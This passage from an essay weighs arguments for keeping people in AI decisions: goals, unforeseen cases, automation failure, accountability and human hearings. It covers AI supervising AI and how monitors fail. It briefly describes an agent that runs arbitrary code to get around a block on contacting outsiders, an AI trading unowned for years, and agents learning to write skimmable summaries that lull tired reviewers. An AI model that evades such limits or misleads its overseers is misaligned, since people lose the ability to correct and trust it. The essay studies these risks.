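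She might still help by reviewing only the cases the software is likely to get wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they stress that this does not prove cause and effect. They divided their own work this way, with AI agents searching for the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers, while the researchers set the criteria and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

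### Goals have to come from people

Five arguments try to show that some human role is permanent. The argument from goals runs as follows:

1. Software that makes decisions needs a goal, and usually several that conflict.
2. Data cannot settle how much of one goal to give up for another, because the answer depends on what people value.
3. The people who own a system or live with its results are entitled to make that choice.
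4. People should therefore set the goals.

This supports only the ownership claim. An operator who sets an energy target in January and never looks at it again has met the requirement. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners widely expected people to move from approving decisions to overseeing them. One thought AI would take over much of the routine checking but people would always define the product.

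Software can often learn what people want by watching them, but the preferences still come from people. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to those preferences, as with the signal on the valley road.

A harder objection is that software can keep pursuing a goal that nobody is still choosing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that there is no technical barrier to setting up an AI to trade shares from accounts it controls. It could carry on for a long time without an owner. The third premise is therefore a moral one, because people can stop setting goals and the argument gives a reason not to let that happen.

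### Unforeseen cases remain

Designers cannot list every situation that will arise, and software does worse in situations unlike those its designers or its training covered. If people do better than software in those situations, an organisation needs people to handle them. This argument supports the supervision claim, but it justifies a person in the loop only for exceptions.

The weak point is the assumption that people do better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes what people contribute, including context, preferences and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. But models keep improving at all of these. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson predicted that defending human judgment for its ability to catch machines' errors "will wear thin". *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026)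 likewise treats human oversight as essential only while people remain at least competitive at the work, including monitoring.

The best reply is that many exceptions depend on a fact that nobody has recorded. A more capable model would still have ordered eggs for the Stockholm café if its notes had not mentioned that the kitchen had no stove. Someone could add that fact, but the next missing fact would be different, and the people in the room would probably notice it first. Their advantage will shrink as cameras and sensors give software a view of the same room.

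Better software also changes which cases reach people. Suppose it passes on 100 cases a week and an engineer solves 80. A few years later it passes on only the ten hardest, and she solves three. She is also out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. The company still pays the same to keep her on call, so it has to decide whether three solved cases a week are worth the money. They probably are if one of them involves a hospital's phone line.

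### Automation fails, and so can its supervisor

The argument from failure is that every complex system eventually breaks in a way its own recovery software does not cover. A second automatic system may break for the same reason, so somebody independent of both has to be able to step in. The AWS and Meta outages fit this argument closely and support the supervision claim, since AWS needed engineers who could switch off its automation. But nobody suggests that those engineers should have approved each address change.

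The main objection is that AI may supervise AI. It already does this better than people in some settings. For example, Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Supervising a longer piece of work is harder. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched recorded runs by other agents and could intervene. Of 149 judgments on runs that were going to succeed, 21 were false alarms, or about 14%.

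Researchers are also working on ways for people to supervise AI systems they could not check directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes debate, in which AI agents argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments, and methods in which one model evaluates another, with human judgment at the top of the chain. It concludes that the evidence is too limited to rank these approaches for agents in real use.

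Adding supervisors helps much less if they make the same errors. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 100, and its supervisor misses one mistake in 100. If the two fail independently, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If they run on similar models and the supervisor misses half of the agent's mistakes, the rate rises to one in 200. Combining forecasts also helps less when their errors are shared. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI to do safety research, warns that current supervision methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

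A person is not automatically independent either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention and skill the job requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on the approvals of tired reviewers learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the reviewers even less careful.

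Proposed remedies include planted errors, regular work without AI, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that better-trained models will make supervision obsolete, partly because users want conflicting things and no agent can suit them all. This is a good reason to expect disputes, but these disputes would be more about goals than failures.

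Human supervision may also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency stops and reversals may not work on agents that act quickly and irreversibly, and that close oversight can cost more than the agent saves. The 3GPP rule that a person's decision overrides the software's helps little once the harm is done.

Someone also has to decide whether the chain of supervisors ends with a person or with a machine that nobody watches. Nobody watches a thermostat, which seems fine because a faulty one does little damage. The supervision claim is therefore strongest where failures are large and hard to undo.

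### Somebody has to answer for the result

The argument from accountability also has several steps:

1. When a decision harms somebody, that person needs someone who can explain it, pay for it and change the practice.
2. Software has no money or legal standing of its own, so it cannot do this.
3. A person or a company therefore has to answer.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that accountability also helps before a decision is made, because people take more care over decisions they expect to justify. If one automated process writes, reviews and tests the code, nobody has that expectation.

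But a company can be liable without anyone reviewing individual decisions. Under strict liability, it pays for harm whether or not it was at fault. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* argues that existing contract, company and injury law can cover harm done by autonomous tools. If the tools became better than human specialists, directors could probably do their duty without paying people to check the tools' work.

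This objection shows that the decision claim cannot be derived from accountability. Cigna's patients, for example, sued the company and not the doctors who had signed. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, takes a similar view of AI agents, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*. Amazon's alternative to constant approvals is to give each agent its own identity and limited permissions, log whom it was acting for, and require human approval only when it is needed.

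Courts need such records to assign liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that without new technical and legal infrastructure, courts will struggle to trace an AI agent's action to the person who should pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that punishing an owner who had no practical way to prevent the harm deters nobody. It proposes that companies created for the purpose should own AI agents, so that the companies' owners risk whatever they have invested.

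The size of that investment affects whether an owner will pay for monitoring. Suppose agents cause $50,000 of harm a year, and $20,000 of monitoring would halve it. An owner who must pay for all the harm would buy the monitoring, because it prevents $25,000 of harm. A company with only $10,000 to lose would not, because the monitoring costs more than that. *How to Count AIs* allows for making owners pay more.

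Accountability therefore supports the ownership claim directly and the supervision claim indirectly, because somebody who has to answer for the results will want the power to set limits and stop the system.

### A hearing from another person

The argument from a human hearing is the only one that could keep a person in individual decisions however good the software becomes:

1. A decision that could seriously harm somebody must consider that person as an individual.
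2. Only another human can give that kind of consideration.
3. People facing such decisions are therefore owed a human who will hear them.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends the first premise on grounds of dignity. It argues that before applying a pattern found in data to someone, the decision-maker should rule out that the person is an exception, and take more care when the possible harm is greater. A careful machine could perhaps do that, so the argument depends on the second premise.

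Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend the human role with role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror can imagine being the defendant, but software cannot be put on trial. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy.

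In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. The reply is persuasive about benefits such as restraint, but less so to people who value being judged by an equal for its own sake.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examined four possible justifications for such a right, including accuracy and the chance to take part. Huq found no general basis for it and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In one of Huq's examples, an Arkansas woman lost housing assistance because an automated check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious person looked into it. But in another, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes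 under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer. Huq would still keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgment.

In an article for Psyche, Huq also warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. That finding concerns review of the algorithm's cases in general, whereas a hearing can add new information. Some Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded because they supplied missing records, but a machine with the same records might have reversed those refusals too. Insurers could test this by sending a random half of appeals to software first and having a doctor recheck every refusal it upheld.

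If the software did as well as a person, dignity would be the only reason for a human hearing. That could still justify one in criminal trials and perhaps for the loss of a home or a job. It seems a weak reason to have a person review a refusal of a $350 vitamin test if the patient would rather have a correct answer by the next morning.

### Should the law forbid full autonomy or require it?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

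They compared the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy for 14 values, such as privacy, safety and accuracy. Several risks, particularly to safety, grow with autonomy. Developers of less autonomous agents can block them from contacting outsiders, but an agent that can run any code may find a way around the block. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and recommend systems that keep some human control.

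Many coding agents now write and run their own code every day, but within limits that people have set, so they are not fully autonomous by this definition. The paper is therefore an argument for permissions and a working off switch, which supports the supervision claim but does not show that a person should approve each command. Its main weakness is that it describes the risks of agents without comparing them with the mistakes people make in the same jobs.

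In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel criticises lawmakers for requiring a person wherever the stakes are high, even if machines do better. She proposes a right to demand automation and a duty to use it where it outperforms people, and would sometimes prohibit human intervention. Her best example is from aviation, where aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if they meet strict instrument standards and fly on autopilot.

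The example shows that high stakes do not always require a human at the controls. But trained pilots are still in the cockpit, so it does not refute the supervision claim. The two positions conflict only where a law would stop people from intervening at all. Lobel has a fair point that a driver who can seize the wheel of a self-driving truck may make it less safe. But a rule could forbid drivers from taking the wheel and still let an operator take the whole fleet off the road.

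Rare disasters are a harder problem for her approach. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. Even if an automatic system made fewer mistakes in a year than the officers did, its average accuracy would be the wrong basis for removing them, because one mistake could start a nuclear war.
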